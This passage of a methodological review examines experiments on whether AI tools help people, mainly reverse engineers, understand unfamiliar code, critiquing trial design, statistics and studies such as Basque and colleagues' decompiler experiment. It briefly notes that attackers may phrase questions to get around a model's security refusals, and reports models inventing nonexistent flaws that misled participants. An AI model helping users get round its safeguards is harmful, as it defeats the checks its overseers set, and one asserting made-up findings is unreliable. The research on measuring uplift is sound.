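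The suggestions made no significant difference to correctness or time. Questions took an estimated 26 seconds longer with DIRTY, but given the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 seconds less to about a minute more. Similarly, the odds of a right answer could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 times as high with DIRTY as without. A large gain in speed is therefore unlikely for these questions, but a moderate gain in correctness is still possible.

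One question asked participants to match three inputs of a function to their purposes. DIRTY had proposed sensible names but attached two of them to the wrong inputs. Almost everyone with the ordinary output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's names got it wrong. Participants who avoided the mistake had typically checked how the code used each input, while those who made it had relied on the names. Across the whole study, participants who answered wrongly also tended to think more highly of the data types DIRTY suggested.

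Participants nevertheless clearly preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's placeholders, though they had no clear preference about the data types. For one function, people with DIRTY's suggestions were more often right and faster on average, yet many complained that the suggested types had hindered them. Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to whether the tool helped, since they could overstate or understate its benefit.

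On nearly every machine-learning score, participants tended to take longer when the names matched the originals more closely. On one score, a closer match went with more correct answers; on another, it went with fewer; and on three, there was no clear relationship. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not predict gains in comprehension.

The evidence that a closer match slows people down is weak, though. With only four functions, a score can do little more than rank them, and one function that is hard for some other reason can reverse the result. Three of the scores gave exactly the same correlations. The researchers also compared the scores with how well people performed with DIRTY, rather than with how much better they did than people without it. The study gives good reason not to rely on the scores, but it can't show that better names are harmful.

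Newer tools based on language models may do better than DIRTY, but their output can also be misleading. *Decaf* (2026) gives an example of code from one such decompiler that is wrong, even though it is easy to read and has meaningful names. A study that asks people only which output they prefer could miss such an error. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 participants could check for errors because they had the original source code and test cases. They judged which of four decompiled versions best preserved each function's behaviour and which best helped them understand it. Yang's participants had no source code, and they preferred DIRTY's names overall, although some of those names had led many of them to a wrong answer.

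### Other pitfalls in comprehension experiments

Feitelson's list of pitfalls covers the code, the task, the measurements and the participants. He drew it from personal experience and offers it as a basis for discussion, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

The code may mislead people in ways the researchers didn't intend. In one experiment, people read six real functions with either their original variable names or the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. For three of the functions, the original names saved no significant time, and all the mistakes came from people who had seen those names. Someone who recognises a textbook sorting routine may also answer from memory, and may be wrong if the researchers have altered the routine.

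Participants may be able to complete a task without using what the researchers are studying. In one experiment, indentation, the spacing that shows which lines belong together, made no difference. But the functions were only 17 lines long and had a simple structure, so participants may have had little need for indentation. Participants also take shortcuts when they can, and read only what the task requires. If their software has a feature that helps with the task, those who know about it have an advantage unrelated to understanding.

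In a study with several tasks, participants often take longer on the first one or two because they are still learning what to do. If discouraged participants drop out, only the stronger ones reach the last tasks, which then look easier than they are. Feitelson recommends putting the tasks in random order.

Participants can lack specific knowledge that the code requires, or not try very hard. Researchers also define "expert" very differently, and some include students near the end of a first degree, so two studies of "experts" may have tested people with very different abilities.

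### What understanding leads to

Wyrich and colleagues also sorted the 95 experiments by research question. In 67, researchers mainly studied what makes code easier or harder to understand, such as the choice of names or the reader's experience. In the other 28, they looked for things that correlate with understanding, such as brain activity. None of the 95 experiments examined the effects of understanding code.

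These four decades of experiments offer no direct support for the claim that program comprehension is a precursor of attacks. A 1987 study by Littman and colleagues, which Wyrich describes, comes closer. It found that developers who systematically traced how data moved through a program were more successful at changing it than those who read only the parts that seemed relevant. But the systematic developers may simply have been better programmers, and changing a program is different from attacking it.

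## Choosing the participants, the code and the comparison

In a randomised trial, chance determines who works with AI, so better programmers are equally likely to end up in either group. The result still depends on whom the researchers recruit, which code they choose and what they compare the AI with.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for these trials, based largely on practice in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. They are a useful checklist for judging a published study, though nobody has yet tested whether following them makes trials of AI more reliable.

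### What the trial estimates

Under the guidelines, researchers should define their estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate, before they collect any data. A full definition specifies the participants, the AI they get, the alternative to it and the outcome. "AI makes experts faster" is too vague about all four. A full definition might be how many times faster professional reverse engineers reach a set understanding score on programs of a certain size when they have a particular model as well as their usual tools, compared with those tools alone.

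Researchers also need to distinguish the effect of offering people AI from the effect of using it. Suppose that using AI saves everyone 20 minutes, but only 80% of the AI group use it. Suppose also that 20% of the control group, who should be working without AI, use it anyway. The groups then differ by 60 percentage points in their use of AI, so their average times differ by only 12 minutes. These 12 minutes are the effect of the offer. Dividing them by the difference in use gives the effect of using AI:

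effect of use = difference in average time ÷ difference in share using AI = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 minutes

This assumes that the offer has no effect on people whose use of AI it doesn't change. The method is still better than comparing users with non-users, because people who turn to AI may be the ones who are struggling. Under the guidelines, the effect of the offer is the main result, which suits an employer who wants to know what will happen if staff get access. The effect of use matters more for judging a determined attacker, who would use the tool.

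### Who counts as an expert

Few experiments on program comprehension have focused on experts. Of the 95 that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed, more than half tested only students and nine (9.5%) tested only professionals. The experiments had between 5 and 277 participants, with a median of 34. If AI helps beginners and experts to different degrees, results from students could be badly misleading about experts.

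The simplest way to identify experts is to ask people how good they are. Basque and colleagues did this and list it among their study's limitations. Their self-described experts had a higher understanding rate than the novices, so the labels were somewhat informative, but a difference in averages doesn't show that every person was in the right group. Years of experience are easier to check, but they measure exposure rather than skill, and someone may have spent all of them on one narrow kind of program.

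A test taken without AI before random assignment is the most direct evidence of skill. The guidelines recommend one, along with a measure of how well people use AI, because researchers can use the results to make the groups comparable. The test's main drawback is that it takes more of the participants' time.

A trial's own results are a poor way to identify experts. If AI helps weaker participants, some of them will score well enough to count as experts, and their success will be mistaken for expert performance. The top scorers have also probably been a little lucky. Doria and colleagues ranked Basque's participants by their understanding rate on each program and took the ten best as their standard for judging agents. Those ten would tend to do worse on another program, so the standard is somewhat harder for the agents to meet and a poor estimate of how experts normally perform.

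Even real experts may be the wrong participants for a study of attacks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of an earlier paper on uplift studies, draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running them. These researchers often want to learn about malicious actors but have to recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost also limits whom they can recruit. One interviewee tested law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

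Pay can affect who takes part and how hard they try. Basque and colleagues gave a $50 gift card to people who finished the session, and their 48 participants spent more than two hours each on average. That is a small reward for a professional, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. The results therefore apply best to experts with some practice using AI.

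### Code that is new to the reader and the model

The participants must not already know the code they are given. According to Wyrich and colleagues, only three of the 95 studies gave this as a reason for choosing their code. Others probably met the requirement without saying so, because in 38 studies the researchers wrote the code themselves. But 25 studies deliberately chose code that suited beginners, such as well-known sorting algorithms, which an expert may recognise immediately.

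Code can also be new to the participants but not to the model. A language model may have been trained on the source code of an open-source program, or on a published solution to a puzzle, and can then reproduce memorised material instead of analysing the code. An experiment with such code will overstate how much the model would help the analyst with her old file-sharing program, whose source code was never public. In Wyrich's review, 22 studies used open-source code and 21 reused code from earlier studies, while only three used private code from companies. These choices did little harm when participants worked without language models, but they can seriously distort the results of a trial of AI.

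Reusing code does make results comparable. Doria and colleagues could compare agents with people only because both had worked on the same two programs. But once researchers publish a program and its solutions, later models may train on them, so test material can lose its value within a model generation or two.

The code should also be large enough to pose the problems of real programs. Many researchers keep it short so that participants can finish. Wyrich and colleagues mention studies that aimed for 3 to 24 lines, 30 to 70 lines, and 50 to 100 lines. Experts can find their way around 50 lines without help, so such a study would miss any effect AI has on the overview stage of reverse engineering.

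Testing on small programs can also make the AI look more useful than it would be on larger ones. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs against a window of a million tokens, or word fragments. Depending on the group of programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large for it after decompiling. On the two test programs, models with windows of that size never filled more than 6% of them. Of the 48 human participants, 39 agreed that the test programs were representative of real software. They may be right about the kind of work involved, but the result could still change when the whole program does not fit in a model's window.

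The larger the programs are, the fewer each participant can study in the time available. If a trial uses only one or two programs, researchers can't tell whether AI helps with programs in general or just with those two. To cover more programs, they have to use smaller ones or ask for more of the participants' time.

### What the control group has

The measured effect of AI depends as much on the control group's tools as on the AI. The guidelines list several options for the control group, including no tool, a different tool and whatever people normally use. If the participants are experts, letting the control group use its normal tools is usually most informative. If researchers take away tools that experts rely on, the AI may look useful only because it replaces those tools.

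In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, both groups had the decompiler IDA Pro but could not run the program. This restriction was fair to both groups, but the reverse engineers in Votipka's study tested many of their guesses by running the program. People who can do this may need a model's explanation less, but they might also get more from the model, for instance by checking its suggestions quickly. It is therefore unclear whether the restriction made the model seem more or less helpful.

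"Without AI" has also become hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI features, so a control group with ordinary web access may get AI help without looking for it. Blocking web access avoids this but removes a tool that participants would normally use. A third option is to let the control group use the models they already have. The trial then measures what a new model adds to existing ones, which is useful for deciding whether to release it, but the measured effect can be small even if the total effect of AI is large.

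People in the control group may also use AI against the rules. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasts this with drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. Researchers can hand out locked-down computers, block websites, or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules. These measures work best in short sessions. A trial lasting weeks is closer to real work, but gives participants more opportunity to cheat or to swap advice with someone in the other group.

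Participants also know which group they are in. Those without AI may become discouraged, which exaggerates its benefit, or work harder to prove a point, which understates it. The people who mark the answers should not be told which group each participant was in, since an enthusiast for AI might mark its users generously. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same software, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise the effect of a better interface could be mistaken for the effect of the AI.

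### Which AI people get, and how well they use it

A trial tests one AI set-up rather than AI in general. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of 48 studies, Basque's participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. That model dates from 2024, so results for it are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The way the model receives the code can matter as much as the model itself. Doria and colleagues had Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, analyse one program by requesting pieces of it through tools, and it scored 3.2 points out of 7. It scored 6.8 when its prompt contained the whole decompiled program. The strongest models showed no clear gain from such a change. If a trial gives people a model through an awkward tool, researchers may therefore find little benefit and mistakenly attribute that to the model.

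Participants also need practice using the AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks over eight weeks. About 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The trial therefore measured both what the models could do and how well these people used them. Training would reduce this problem, but if only the AI group receives it, the training may cause part of the gain. Researchers can avoid this by training the control group with its own tools for the same length of time.

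How much practice participants get with the tool should depend on the question. According to one of Paskov's interviewees, people often confuse how well users perform with a model today and how well they will perform after years of experience. An expert who first uses a tool on the morning of the trial can only provide evidence about performance today.

Some models refuse to answer questions about security, so a trial with such a model measures its abilities and its restrictions together. That is the right test of a public product, but an attacker may have a model without those restrictions or know how to phrase questions to get around them. A small effect is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how often the model refused.

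How often a model refuses can change during a study. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison is still fair if an update reaches everyone at the same point in their work, although it then measures the effect of a changing product. But if some people finish before the update and others start after it, the AI group has received two different treatments. Researchers can prevent this if the developer guarantees a fixed version for the length of the study.

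Even when a trial uses a fixed model version, newer models can come out before it ends, as four leading ones did during the biology trial. METR therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker automated tests that developers can repeat for every model. METR also warns that trials with experts will be considerably harder than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original work is harder to define.

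### One condition per person or both

A study can have each person work both with and without AI (a within-subject design) or split people into one group with AI and one without (a between-subject design). Of the 94 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues classified, 69 were within-subject and 25 were between-subject.

The within-subject design has a large advantage because people differ so much in skill. In Mantovani's study, novices took almost four times as long as experts, and a gap that size can easily hide a moderate effect of AI. Comparing each person's performance with and without AI removes most of the variation caused by differences in skill.

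But a program is unfamiliar to someone only the first time they see it, so each person needs at least two programs. If everyone used AI on the easier one, AI would look more helpful than it is. Half the participants should therefore use AI on the first program and half on the second. The order matters too, since people get faster with practice and slower when they are tired. Two orders and two ways of assigning the AI make four possible schedules, and a balanced trial puts about a quarter of the participants on each. Only 45 of the 69 within-subject experiments (65%) randomised or balanced the order of the tasks.

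Balancing the order of the tasks doesn't stop the first from affecting the second. Someone who watches a model analyse one program may copy its approach on the next, and so do better without AI than they usually would. Basque and colleagues assigned AI at random to one of each person's two programs and made the programs very different, so that experience of one would not help with the other. People could still have reused a method, though probably not an answer. The researchers also compared different people on each program instead of comparing each person with themselves, which gave up much of the extra precision the design allows.

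A between-subject trial avoids such carry-over but depends on the groups being equally skilled. Random assignment may not achieve this when groups are small. If a researcher randomly splits ten strong and ten weak analysts into two groups of ten, there is an 18% chance that one group gets at least seven of the strong ones. Researchers can prevent this by dividing people by skill, then randomising within each level. The guidelines recommend doing so in blocks for any trial with fewer than 500 people. Only six of the 25 between-subject experiments in Wyrich's review balanced their groups by experience or skill.

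### How many people

The number of participants limits how small an effect a trial can detect. Take an invented trial with 24 people in each group, each working on one program. Assume that the researchers use the usual 5% test, so that they would report an effect in one trial in twenty even if AI did nothing. Assume also that they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The smallest effect they can reliably detect is about

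(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.81 standard deviations

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another.

Turning this into a speed-up requires another assumption, about how much people's times vary. Suppose that the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a typical time of 60 minutes, about two thirds of people would then take between 36 and 99 minutes. The smallest detectable difference between the logarithms is 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.40. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between times, in this case e^0.40 ≈ 1.5, so AI would have to make people about 1.5 times as fast for this trial to detect the effect reliably. If skills were more mixed and the standard deviation were 0.8, AI would have to make them 1.9 times as fast.

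The table shows the results of the same calculation for other designs, always with 80% power and a standard deviation of 0.5. The last row also uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between a person's log times on the two programs.

| Design | Test | Smallest effect, in standard deviations | Smallest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 people per group (34 in all, Wyrich's median) | 5% | 0.96 | 1.6 times |
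| 24 people per group | 5% | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| 24 people per group | 0.5% | 1.05 | 1.7 times |
| 48 people, each with and without AI | 5% | 0.40 | 1.2 times |

A null result from the trial with 24 people per group would therefore be compatible with a wide range of effects. If AI really made people 1.25 times as fast, the trial would miss it about two times in three. Even if both groups took the same typical time, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.33 times slower to 1.33 times faster. A significant result from a small trial tends to exaggerate the effect, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

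To show that AI makes little difference, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that matters and then show that the data rule it out. When Doria and colleagues compared agents with the ten best humans, they set this margin at one point out of seven. On one program, the three leading commercial models scored 0.43 points lower than the humans on average, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.92 points, which is within the margin. On the other program, the models were 1.5 points behind, which is outside it. The trial with 24 people per group could not rule out a 1.2-fold speed-up even if it measured no difference.

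The guidelines set a stricter standard than most studies meet. They recommend testing new claims about the effects of AI at the 0.5% significance level, and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. Under the assumptions above, that effect is a speed-up of 1.16 to 1.22 times, and detecting it would take roughly 170 to 300 people per group. Basque and colleagues reached only 153 practitioners with their online survey, and 43% of those were students. A within-subject trial would need about 85 to 150 people in all, if the correlation of 0.5 holds. The guidelines estimate that testing whether AI helps experts less than novices takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect.

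After trying out a test protocol with volunteers, the researchers behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Their argument is reasonable for small samples. A recording of ten experts can show that they followed a model's wrong guess for half an hour, while a comparison of average times would show only that they were slow. But a description doesn't measure whether AI makes experts 1.1 times or twice as fast, and the case for treating program comprehension as an early warning depends on that number. Researchers who can recruit only a few experts can still report the range of effects that their data allow, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to state what their sample is too small to show.

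## The experiment that timed reverse engineers with and without a language model

Basque and colleagues ran the closest published test of whether AI helps experts understand unfamiliar code. They presented it in February 2026 at NDSS, a security research conference, where it won a distinguished paper award. AI roughly doubled the novices' average understanding rate but made no clear difference to the experts' rate. However, the models dated from about 2024, and the software mostly showed the models one routine at a time.

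### How the experiment worked

The researchers began with an online survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two thirds found the models helpful only some of the time. Respondents liked having the models explain decompiled code and rename its variables, but complained of misleading answers, shallow explanations and poor results on code that was long, scrambled or full of mathematics. The most common use was asking for a summary of a routine, which 64% had done, while only 17% had asked a model to look for vulnerabilities.

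The researchers built the common uses into the decompiler IDA Pro as six commands. Participants could have the model summarise a routine, recognise a well-known algorithm, rename the routine, rename its variables, look for vulnerabilities or explain a standard library function. They could also ask questions in a chat window and choose among five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each command sent the model only the routine in question, without the context of the whole program.

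The researchers wrote two new programs with advice from a team of 13 experts, so the programs are unlikely to have been in the training data of the models of the time. One is a server that answers requests from other computers, and the other manages encrypted files. Each has 26 routines and fewer than 500 lines of source code. Participants did not get the source code, and had to work out how someone could obtain a hidden piece of text and explain the method in writing, without actually obtaining the text. The experiment therefore tested how well participants understood the programs, including their flaws, but not whether they could carry out an attack.

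The 48 participants were 24 self-described experts, with six years' experience on average, and 24 novices, with two. Everyone worked on both programs in random order, with the AI switched on for one of them at random. They worked remotely in a browser and ended each session when they felt they understood enough. The recordings cover 109 hours and 1,517 requests to the AI, or about 32 per session with AI. In a talk on the study, Basque and colleagues reported 728 requests from experts and 789 from novices, so the experts used the tool nearly as much as the novices did.

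Two researchers independently marked the 96 explanations out of 8, with seven points for specific facts and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on every point in 82 of them, which is good agreement for this kind of marking. The paper doesn't report whether the markers knew which explanations came from sessions with AI.

### Novices gained, experts did not clearly gain

Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a rise the researchers report as 98.55%. These rounded rates are consistent with any rise between about 44% and 114%, so only the researchers have the data to confirm the exact figure. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.03) but not at the stricter 0.5% level that some guidelines recommend for new claims.

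The paper also reports an effect size of 0.38, apparently measured as Cliff's delta. This means that a randomly chosen novice session with AI would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen novice session without it about 69% of the time. This is a better guide to what a novice can expect than the doubled average, because a few very fast people can raise an average a lot.

The novices' results with AI were very uneven. When the researchers ranked all 48 sessions with AI by understanding rate, novices accounted for five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. The top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten 0.02. Some novices with AI kept up with the best experts while others understood almost nothing, so the claim that AI brought novices to expert level holds only for the average. The researchers don't publish the same ranking for sessions without AI, which would show whether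 AI widened the spread or novices varied just as much without it.

The paper reports a marginal gain for the experts that was not statistically significant. It gives their average rate without AI as 0.08 points a minute, but omits their rate with AI and the range of effects consistent with the data. The trial would probably have detected a doubling like the novices', but with 24 experts it could easily have missed a moderate gain. "Experts gain little" is a fair description of the result, but the experiment doesn't show that they gained nothing.

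The marking scheme may explain part of the difference between the groups. Five of the 14 specific points across the two programs are for naming a standard algorithm, such as a common encryption method. Experienced analysts often recognise these unaided, while novices can copy the name from the model. Novices averaged about three points per program, so gaining one or two this way would have raised their scores a lot. The researchers don't report which points each group earned.

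When asked afterwards, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that AI had let them understand routines faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts agreed. The experts' overall rates give little support to that impression, although it may have been accurate for certain routines.

### Checking the arithmetic

The paper gives each group's average score and time on each program. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

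| Group and program | Average score | Average minutes | Points a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, server | 5.38 | 64.55 | 0.083 |
| Experts, file manager | 4.21 | 69.32 | 0.061 |
| Novices, server | 3.79 | 70.70 | 0.054 |
| Novices, file manager | 2.46 | 69.89 | 0.035 |

The times add up to the published total of 109 hours, so the averages look sound. But the averages combine sessions with and without AI, so readers can't use them to check the main result.

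The researchers' figures for unaided work are inconsistent. To confirm that the self-described experts were better than the novices, they compared the two groups on the program each person had done without AI. They report average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, but these are exactly the averages over all sessions, including those with AI. They also give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in this comparison, but as 0.04 when they report the benefit of AI.

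The researchers may have accidentally included the sessions with AI in the first comparison, which would explain both oddities. The novices' rate would then be the average of 0.04 and 0.07, about 0.06. The experts' figure of 0.08 comes from the same comparison, so it would include sessions with AI too. If the scores are instead labelled correctly, novices must also have averaged 3.12 with AI, since half the sessions had AI, and their entire gain came from finishing sooner. They would have needed roughly half the time, which the researchers would probably have mentioned. A mislabelled average is more likely, and it would mean readers can't tell whether novices understood more with AI or just stopped earlier.

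The programs may also have been less evenly matched than the researchers intended. They have nearly identical scores on standard complexity measures, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well people understood them without AI. But both groups averaged over a point less on the file manager than on the server. This would distort the result if, by chance, more novices had AI on the server, the easier program. If 15 of the 24 novices had AI on the server and nine had it on the file manager, that alone would make AI look about 11% better at the rates in the table. This is far too little to explain a doubling, but it could matter for a small effect among experts.

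Several smaller figures in the paper also disagree:

| Result | Figures given | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' speed on standard algorithms with AI | "up to" 2.4 times faster; time down by 238%; "at least" 248% faster | About 2.4 times as fast or more, since time cannot fall by over 100% |
| Model better than people at naming standard algorithms | Called significant, with p = 0.4 | Perhaps a misprint for 0.04; otherwise not significant |
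| Extra names, comments and data types with AI | "At least 66%" more; but 54 to 84 for experts and 41 to 67 for novices | 56% and 63% more |
| Participants who found the programs realistic | 39 of 48 in the text; 31 in the table of answers | Unclear |
| Participants who found them equally difficult | 43 of 48 in the text; 31 in the table of answers | Unclear |

None of these issues changes the main finding, but they mean that readers should not rely on any single percentage in the paper. Outsiders cannot resolve them because the researchers do not release individual results, even on request, to protect participants' privacy.

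### Where the experts' time went

The software also recorded how long people looked at each routine. With AI, experts spent significantly less time on four routines, all of which implement standard algorithms for jobs such as compression and sorting. They spent significantly longer, at least three times as long, on two routines of custom code.

With about 50 routines to compare, two or three differences would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect, and the researchers don't say whether they corrected for this here. The speed-up on standard algorithms is probably still real. Only 13 of the 50 routines they classified implement a standard algorithm, so four routines picked at random would all do so about 0.3% of the time. The evidence for the slowdown is weaker, because two routines picked at random would both be custom more than half the time.

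A rough calculation shows how these effects could cancel out. Experts spent about two and a half minutes on an average routine. If the six routines were typical, AI saved an expert six or seven minutes in total on the four standard ones and added at least ten on the two custom ones, across both programs. The real times may be different, but a large speed-up on a few short routines need not shorten the whole job.

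The reason for the slowdown is uncertain. EURECOM, a French research institute where some of the team work, published a summary suggesting that experts often used the time they saved to study the custom code. It also says that having to check the AI's answers can cancel out its benefits. If the experts had used the saved time productively, their understanding rate should have risen, but it did not clearly rise. Time spent checking answers is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not measure it.

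### Names that people wrote and names that the model wrote

Reverse engineers record what they learn by adding names, comments and data types to the decompiled code. Basque and colleagues found that people who added more of these themselves tended to score higher. The number the model added had no significant relationship with the score.

The researchers suggest that choosing a name helps people understand a routine, because it forces them to commit to a guess about what the routine does. If so, that is a reason not to let a model do all the naming. But people can only name what they have already understood, so understanding might lead to naming instead. Also, finding one significant correlation and one non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. That requires testing the difference directly, and the researchers report no such test.

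The same doubt applies to a pattern they recommend, which is to ask for a summary of a routine and then rename the routine yourself. Participants who did this tended to have higher understanding rates. The practice may help people understand the code, or it may just be what they do when a summary makes sense to them.

The model's names also varied in quality. For routines that implement a standard algorithm, 85% of its names matched the real purpose, compared with 66% of the participants' names. For the other 37 routines, 57% of the model's names and 65% of the participants' names matched, a difference that was not significant. An analyst could therefore put some trust in a name that identifies a standard algorithm, but should treat the model's name for custom code as a guess.

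Poor names can slow people down even when they still reach the right answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with an older renaming tool, the people who answered one question correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with the tool's names than without them. The tool had given one variable a name suggesting that it held a routine's final result, but the routine never returned that variable. The researchers suspect that this sent readers searching for the actual result.

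### Invented flaws

Participants used the command that looks for vulnerabilities only 34 times, and those who used it more tended to score lower. Participants who were stuck may have been more likely to use it, so this doesn't prove that the command lowered their scores.

More direct evidence comes from three participants who reported a nonexistent flaw in the server after the model suggested it. According to the paper, they spent at least 231% longer than average on the routines concerned. Basque and colleagues added in their talk that all three submitted an incorrect solution early. They also described the 231% as a slowdown in the understanding rate, which is impossible because a rate cannot fall by more than 100%.

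The understanding rate understates the harm of an early wrong answer, because the time is shorter too.

The talk reports three of these errors in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This counts only the made-up claims that ended up in a participant's explanation. One expert complained that the model had wrongly reported another flaw, so the true error rate was higher. Counting the errors that participants believed is still useful, but it measures their judgement as well as the model's reliability.

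EURECOM's summary errs in the opposite direction, attributing false leads in about 20% of sessions to AI suggestions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 explanations contained some misunderstanding, but ten of these came from sessions without AI. The researchers traced misunderstandings to an invented flaw in three of the 48 sessions with AI, or about 6%.

### The habits of the fastest participants

To find out what makes AI useful, the researchers compared the ten people with the highest understanding rates in their AI session to the ten with the lowest. The two groups did not differ significantly in total requests, but the faster group made about half as many per routine (1.7 against 3.4) and used AI less on long routines.

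The timing of requests also seemed to matter. Nine of the top ten made all their requests about a routine the first time they opened it, and people who worked this way averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for all users. The researchers conclude that AI helps most when someone first opens a routine and that repeated questions help less and less.

The comparison can't show whether that advice is sound. An easy routine needs one question and one visit, while a confusing one needs several, so repeated questions may be a symptom of slow progress rather than its cause. The researchers also chose the groups by understanding rate, which favours people who stop early, and people in a hurry are less likely to go back to anything. Testing the advice would require randomly assigning people to ask early or late.

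People who often used language models for reverse engineering did not do measurably better with them than people who used them less, though they made fewer requests, about 20 per program instead of 35. So lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the experts' small gain, at least with these simple commands.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is good evidence about experts who read small programs with help from a model of the GPT-4o generation. It covers both programs from start to finish, compares people with and without AI by assigning access at random, and grades their explanations rather than how they felt. Few other studies of reverse engineering do all of this.

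The experiment's design also limited what AI could do for an expert. Much of an expert's work is finding out how routines depend on one another, but the commands gave the model only a single routine. Participants could describe the rest of the program in the chat window, though they used the chat only 75 times. No agent explored the program on its own, and nobody could run the program to test a suggestion. Experts might have gained more from the same models if the models had been given all the code.

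Language models could help more or less with larger programs than they did in this experiment. A model that picked out the few routines that matter might save an analyst a lot of time in a program with thousands of them, but very little in one with 26. But Basque and colleagues also found signs that the models did worse on longer routines, and the programs they tested contained no deliberately scrambled code.

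Participants could choose when to stop, which affects every result that depends on the understanding rate. Reporting scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI would have shown whether people traded understanding for speed. Participants could also still use the AI while writing their explanations, so the scores don't measure what they understood without it.

### Later experiments

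There appears to be no published repeat of this experiment, and no trial measuring how much the models of 2026 help expert reverse engineers. The evaluation of BinREx, an automated analysis agent, may be an exception, since Doria and colleagues say it included a human study.

The most similar later trial, reported in *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025), involved students and a much weaker model. The researchers trained a small language model to explain low-level instructions. It runs offline on a single high-end gaming graphics card, which suits analysts who are not allowed to send code to an outside company. A class of cybersecurity students had three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless imitation of malicious software. Some had comments and a chat window from the trained model, some had the same from the model before that training, and a control group had no AI.

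The results cover 43 students. Of those with the specially trained model, 53% found the program's purpose, compared with 31% of those with the original model and 33% of those without AI. These differences were not statistically significant. The 53% and 31% don't fit the stated group sizes of 16 and 18, but they do fit eight of 15 and five of 16, so three students seem to be missing from the count. The paper's p-value of 0.916 for the special model against the control group comes from testing the wrong direction. Testing whether the special model did better gives about 0.30, which is still not significant.

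Students with the special model agreed more strongly that it had helped them understand individual lines (p = 0.031), but the other two ratings showed no significant difference. With nine students in the control group and only one program tested, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Students who used the original model did no better than students without AI, so the benefit of an assistant may depend heavily on the model.

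The experts' result from 2024 and 2025 may no longer hold. The best agents that Doria and colleagues tested in 2026 roughly matched the ten best participants, although the agents may have seen the programs' source code in training, since it was public by then. An expert who started from such an agent's explanation would have far more help than a summary of one routine provides.

It would also make the understanding rate useless as a measure of the expert. The agents' explanations of the server earned about 6.7 of the seven specific points in ten and a half minutes, or more than 0.6 points a minute. Experts in the original experiment averaged 0.083 points a minute on that program. Anyone who handed in the agent's explanation unread would appear to understand the server over seven times as fast as those experts did.

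## Experiments with developers on source code new to them

Someone who hands in an agent's explanation without reading it has finished the task without understanding the program. Researchers have found a similar gap between finishing and understanding among software developers, who normally have the source code and want to change a program rather than break into it. Most participants were students and most programs were small, but several of these experiments measured finished work and understanding separately, which few studies of security experts have done.

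### Faster work without a clear gain in understanding

*Faster but Not Wiser*, by Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat window. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a 3,818-line part of a web application that was new to them. They had 30 minutes per feature, and 13 automated tests checked the result. After each feature they answered eight questions about the existing code, worth 15 points in total. One question asked which function to look at to fix a certain bug, and another what removing a certain block of code would do.

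With Copilot, the students finished the first of a feature's three parts in 10.5 minutes on average instead of 21.4, and passed 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. But their scores on the questions did not differ significantly (7.27 points with Copilot and 7.86 without it, p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application and the type of questions when they started using Copilot. Part of the gain in speed and in tests passed is therefore practice, and the experiment cannot show how much. Practice should also have raised the second comprehension score, so it is more surprising that the score did not improve. However, the session took almost two hours, so tiredness may have cancelled out the benefit of practice.

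The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the correlation between a student's two scores was 0.5, the published averages are consistent with scores anywhere from about 2.3 points lower with Copilot to 1.1 points higher. The results can't be converted into an understanding rate either. Students who finished the first part early went on to the next one, so the time they saved on the first part was not time saved on understanding.

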